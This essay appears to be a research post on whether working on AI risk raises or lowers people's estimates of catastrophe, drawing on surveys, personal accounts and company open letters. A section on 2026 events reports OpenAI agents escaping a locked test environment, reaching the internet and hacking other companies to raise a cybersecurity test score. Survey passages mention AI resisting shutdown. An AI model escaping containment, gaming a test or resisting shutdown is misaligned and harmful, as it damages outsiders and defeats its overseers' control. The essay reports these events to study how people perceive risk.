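Some people may become more worried soon after they start. The blogger z0u (2024) took a few months off to study AI safety and enrolled in BlueDot's course. After three sessions, which had covered real failures and hypothetical catastrophes, z0u was struck by "just how inevitable escalation seems to be". One participant's experience may not be typical, but newcomers do spend much of their time reading about what could go wrong. If their estimates of risk rise for three months and then fall for nine, a study that measures them only at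 the start and after a year could miss both changes.

People also seem to join when they are unusually alarmed. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* describes two weeks in 2022 when Yudkowsky published an extremely pessimistic post and AI companies announced impressive new results. Many people became more worried, and some decided to enter the field. If they gave lower estimates of the risk in 2023, it might only have been because the shock had worn off.

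Individual estimates can also change a lot for reasons that are hard to pin down. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%, here's why*, a forum writer explains a rise from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. For the earlier estimate, the writer combined probabilities for 11 claims and got about 37.5%, which seemed far too high, then divided the odds by about 17 to correct for possible biases and other factors. A feeling of control could easily affect how far a writer corrects a number that feels wrong, even in a calculation that looks this precise.

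The Harvard event is still the closest thing to a before-and-after study, though its audience didn't join anything. Kestin and Soares report that participants' average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the reassuring parts of the discussion, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better. They didn't ask whether these experts worked on AI risk or felt able to influence it.

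### Do people who work on the problem give lower estimates?

Without before-and-after estimates, researchers can only compare groups. The most similar questions put to different groups are these:

| Group | Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in work on AI safety and other existential risks, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
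| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk, March 2026 | As for the AI researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% range | 50.5% |

The 59 leaders are deeply involved in the work, and many of them must have more influence than an ordinary engineer. Even if involvement lowers their estimates, their median risk estimate is still five times that of AI researchers in general.

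Working on AI risk might have lowered people's estimates of it, even if those estimates are still high. People who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it, so a leader who now says 25% may have started at 50%.

The questions also differ. The leaders' question has a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which should raise them. The leaders also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, even though they work in the same field.

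The participants may not represent the field well either. One critic objected that the organisers had mainly invited people from a single cluster of opinion, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking on the subject.

Forecasters are harder to compare with these groups. In one tournament, experts and people with good forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the question did not cover permanent disempowerment. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

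No comparable survey of activists seems to exist. The Harvard audience is a poor substitute, because people may go to a talk about the end of the world only out of curiosity.

Older surveys don't reveal a trend. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people who worked on AI risk at places such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, gave the Harvard talk. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30% to his two questions. These are close to the leaders' 25% five years later, but Bensinger asked different people different questions. Even if the medians were identical, individuals' estimates could have changed, because experienced people might have become less worried while frightened newcomers kept arriving.

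The effect of perceived influence on risk estimates may depend on how the question is worded. As *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* quotes it, one of Bensinger's questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. Someone who considered such research hopeless could be almost certain of disaster and still give a low answer, since more research would not have helped. A researcher who came to believe that her work could make a large difference might therefore raise her answer to this question, even if the same belief lowered her answer to the standard one.

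Medians can also hide a change among the most worried people. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* (Grace, 2023) describes a 2022 survey in which AI researchers divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher put 5% on the worst outcome, but Grace thought the most notable change since a similar 2016 survey was a new block of people at the pessimistic end.

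### Controllable technology and influential people

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to asking AI experts about control. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

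The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

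| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
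| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Believing that AI is controllable is different from believing that you can influence what happens. An academic may be confident that someone at an AI company can always turn a system off, without having any say in it. A safety researcher may think that advanced AI will resist being turned off, and still feel influential because so few people are working on the problem. None of Field's nine statements is about the respondent's own influence, so the finding is less similar than it first appears to the research on personal risk, where people who see more control see less danger.

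Explaining the clusters therefore doesn't require a feeling of agency. If AI systems are tools that anyone can turn off, the risk of catastrophe is lower for everybody, and an outsider who believes they are should also estimate a lower risk. The safety researchers may also have been more worried partly because they thought AGI was closer and more achievable with existing methods.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives. So the experts' enthusiasm probably doesn't come from already having all the control they want. However, wanting this kind of control is different from feeling able to prevent a catastrophe.

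Field found that the experts who were least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another idea, scalable oversight, is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

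Knowledge may have made these people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The relation between knowledge and worry is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also had each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a mainstream news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the texts had no clear effect, and people reacted similarly to very different ones. If experts were unconcerned only because they hadn't come across the arguments, we might have expected a larger change. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text.

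At Harvard, in contrast, people who knew more about the arguments did not start out more worried than newcomers. All of them had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, so people who were unfamiliar with the subject and unconcerned about it had probably not come.

Field's survey included very few safety researchers, which is its biggest weakness for our purposes. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which fits 8 out of 86 people who stated their job. All nine of their averages match a whole number divided by 7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their answers differ strikingly from everyone else's, but we can't conclude much about the whole field from seven people.

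### What people say about their own estimates

First-person accounts can show that a way of thinking exists, but not how common it is. Several describe the relation between optimism and work on AI risk differently from the theory that the work makes people optimistic.

Some people are optimistic about AI risk before they start working on it. In *You will be OK*, a professor who works at an AI company on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) writes that he chose the work partly because "I am optimistic that it can be (to a large extent) solved". He adds that he could be wrong. If many people choose alignment work for this reason, those who do it will look optimistic even if the work has never changed anyone's mind. In the comments, one reader suspects "an extremely strong selection effect" for optimism at AI companies.

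The professor also advises people to focus on the futures they can influence and not to worry constantly about the rest. This advice may make them feel better without lowering their estimates of the risk.

Some people are cheerful without being optimistic. Galchen describes a lecture Geoffrey Hinton gave to students in Chicago in 2024, in which he seemed to be in high spirits and certain that everything would go terribly wrong. He told them, "I timed my life perfectly," because he expected to die before the end. Hinton's stated estimate of 10% to 20% is far from certainty, so his tone could have misled a listener about his estimate as well as his mood.

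Another alignment researcher, talking at a party in London in 2022, was excited about his ideas but said that he and his colleagues were "not super hopeful, but we're trying". He said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need one. This is hearsay, but it is useful evidence because if working on the problem had made these people feel safe, they might have saved more for old age.

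*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* puts the chance that things turn out well at perhaps 3% or 5%. Its writer keeps working to be able to help if one of the gloomy assumptions turns out to be wrong, and warns readers against comforting themselves with the thought that "things are currently doomed but my plan will work". A feeling of control might produce almost exactly this bias, and the warning shows that at least one person in the field considers it a real temptation.

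The same writer also feels tempted to *raise* the estimate, because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and someone who has given up hope has less to fear from bad news. Neither temptation involves justifying a sacrifice, so both are further reasons why involvement might make people more pessimistic.

Campaigners can work for a result they don't expect. A MIRI employee who commented on *You will be OK* doesn't think that laws, economic trouble or public opinion will slow AI down much, but is trying to slow it down anyway. One of the 59 leaders called for much more work on a slowdown or pause, and agreed that it would be "a heavy lift" but thought the alternatives looked fragile. Both seem to campaign because they think the danger is great, and campaigning doesn't seem to have made it feel small to either of them.

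Other writers suspect that the culture around AI safety encourages too much optimism. One did a two-week work trial at an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good and funds much work on AI risk. The writer didn't get the job, and their file included the comment "a bit of a downer", although colleagues at other jobs had found them unusually positive. The writer concluded that the movement is strongly biased towards believing that any problem can be solved, partly because ambitious people get more done if they assume they will succeed.

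This writer also works on AI risk some of the time and prefers to be optimistic while doing so. But when choosing where to donate, the writer thinks the chances of success are much lower and gives the money to malaria prevention. If others also keep a more optimistic view for work than for everything else, they may answer a survey differently at the office than at home. However, the writer's optimism is about how well safety work is likely to succeed, and the writer doesn't say that working on AI changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

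Social pressure can also push estimates of risk up. A data scientist who helped to run a local effective altruism group spent years avoiding the question of AI risk. The data scientist eventually realised that one reason was a fear of concluding that it didn't matter, which would have been awkward among friends who thought it did. Someone in that position has a motive to keep their estimate high, even if they feel they have no influence over AI.

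### People who work for AI companies

Employees of companies that build advanced AI need separate treatment. One who gives a low estimate may feel influential, but she may also be loyal to her colleagues, know about her employer's unpublished safety results, or own shares in the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic grew from a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity into one worth $1 trillion, while losing some of its allies in the safety movement. At that valuation, employees with shares could lose a great deal of money if the public came to see the technology as too dangerous to sell.

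Anthropic has compared its employees with the public, but mainly on questions other than catastrophic risk. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. None of the key findings concerns catastrophe. The closest is about unemployment, and a person who expects AI to take millions of jobs may not expect it to kill anyone.

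A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. With a sample of employees that large, a question about catastrophe would have been very informative, especially if Anthropic had also asked the employees how much influence they felt they had.

People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was much the same among employees and the public. The two groups seem to disagree about what AI will be able to do, but not about what would follow. Researchers could similarly ask both groups how likely a catastrophe would be if AI can do most office work by 2030. If the groups agreed on that figure but not on the overall risk, their disagreement would probably be about how fast AI will improve, and a feeling of control would be an unlikely explanation for it.

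An open letter from July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", shows that many employees are at least worried enough to want a way of slowing down. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. On the first day there were 1,134 of them, all from companies building the most advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A day later there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

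Signing the letter doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, though. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign, much as people insure a house that they don't expect to burn down. Signing wasn't necessarily disloyal, either. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI itself expected that the world might one day need to pace AI development. The letter is evidence against the idea that building AI makes people feel fully in control of it, since the signatories asked a government for help.

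In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time important members of staff who stayed publicly endorsed the concern. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, criticises the company for building ever more powerful systems while holding on to its reputation for safety. The engineers in her title clearly haven't convinced themselves that they are safe.

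Resignations can lower a company's average estimate of AI risk without changing anyone's mind. Suppose nine members of a team put the risk at 10% and the tenth puts it at 60%. Their average is 15%, and it falls to 10% if the tenth member resigns.

The public statements of company leaders are an even worse guide to how involvement affects estimates of risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail". He also called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If that belief makes disaster more likely, a leader has a reason to sound confident whatever he thinks the odds are. Amodei also has far more influence over AI than most people, so some of his confidence in what people can do may be justified.

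### Events in 2026 that should have changed estimates

A researcher who tracked people's estimates of AI risk through 2026 would have had to account for the effect of dramatic news. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

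This is a good reason for many people to raise their estimates, because it shows that an AI system can break out of a test and harm outsiders in pursuit of a trivial goal. How much they should raise them depends on what they expected. If an engineer's estimate was 20%, and she thinks such an escape was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, she should raise it to 33%. Someone who thought an escape that year was almost certain in either case should hardly change her estimate.

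The reaction to the escape gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI had to pause its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company and others might have to "pace the rate of AI development". This is encouraging for anyone who had assumed that no leading company would ever stop, even briefly. The employees' letter also makes a serious response to the danger a little more likely. If the engineer thinks the risk is 30% with a weak response and 5% with a strong one, and the letter raises her chance of a strong response from 40% to 50%, her estimate of the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%.

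She should be careful not to count the same good news twice, since the letter appeared a week after OpenAI's announcement and some people may have signed it because of the escape. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down, which is much less than actually slowing down.

Someone who joined a safety project in June and was more worried by August may have been reacting to the escape, so a researcher would also need to survey outsiders on the same dates for comparison.

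### Which predictions can researchers test now?

A first test would add one question to an ordinary survey. Researchers could ask people who work on AI risk to estimate the chance of catastrophe and to say how much they think their own work changes it. If feeling in control lowers estimates, those who feel more influential should generally give lower ones. The answers couldn't show which belief came first, but finding no relation would be some evidence against the theory.

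The survey would have to be larger than the one of 59 leaders. With 59 people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .36 or stronger. Even the strongest correlation between perceived control and one's own risk in Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review was .33. To detect a correlation of .2, researchers would need about 194 people. MATS and BlueDot could probably find that many among their alumni and applicants.

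Training programmes could also test when people's estimates of AI risk change, because they are in contact with participants from application until after the course, which ends on a fixed date. Their questionnaires could ask about other dangers, and about AI risk with and without a serious effort to prevent it.

How people respond to good and bad news is harder to test, because nobody knows when the next surprise will come. But AI companies and institutes regularly publish safety test results, so researchers could ask safety workers and well-informed outsiders in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of risk.

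Researchers could start even sooner by taking estimates that people have already published online and matching their dates to changes in those people's careers. But people who publish estimates are unusual, and they may be more likely to post when their estimate has changed a lot. This method could find people whose estimates fell after joining, but it couldn't show how common that is.

Employees of AI companies would be the hardest group to study. An independent organisation would have to run the survey and keep the answers anonymous, since few people will tell their employer that its product might end the world. The survey should also ask how many shares in the company each person owns and whether they have seen unpublished safety results. Without those answers, researchers couldn't separate the effect of feeling influential from the effects of money or inside knowledge.
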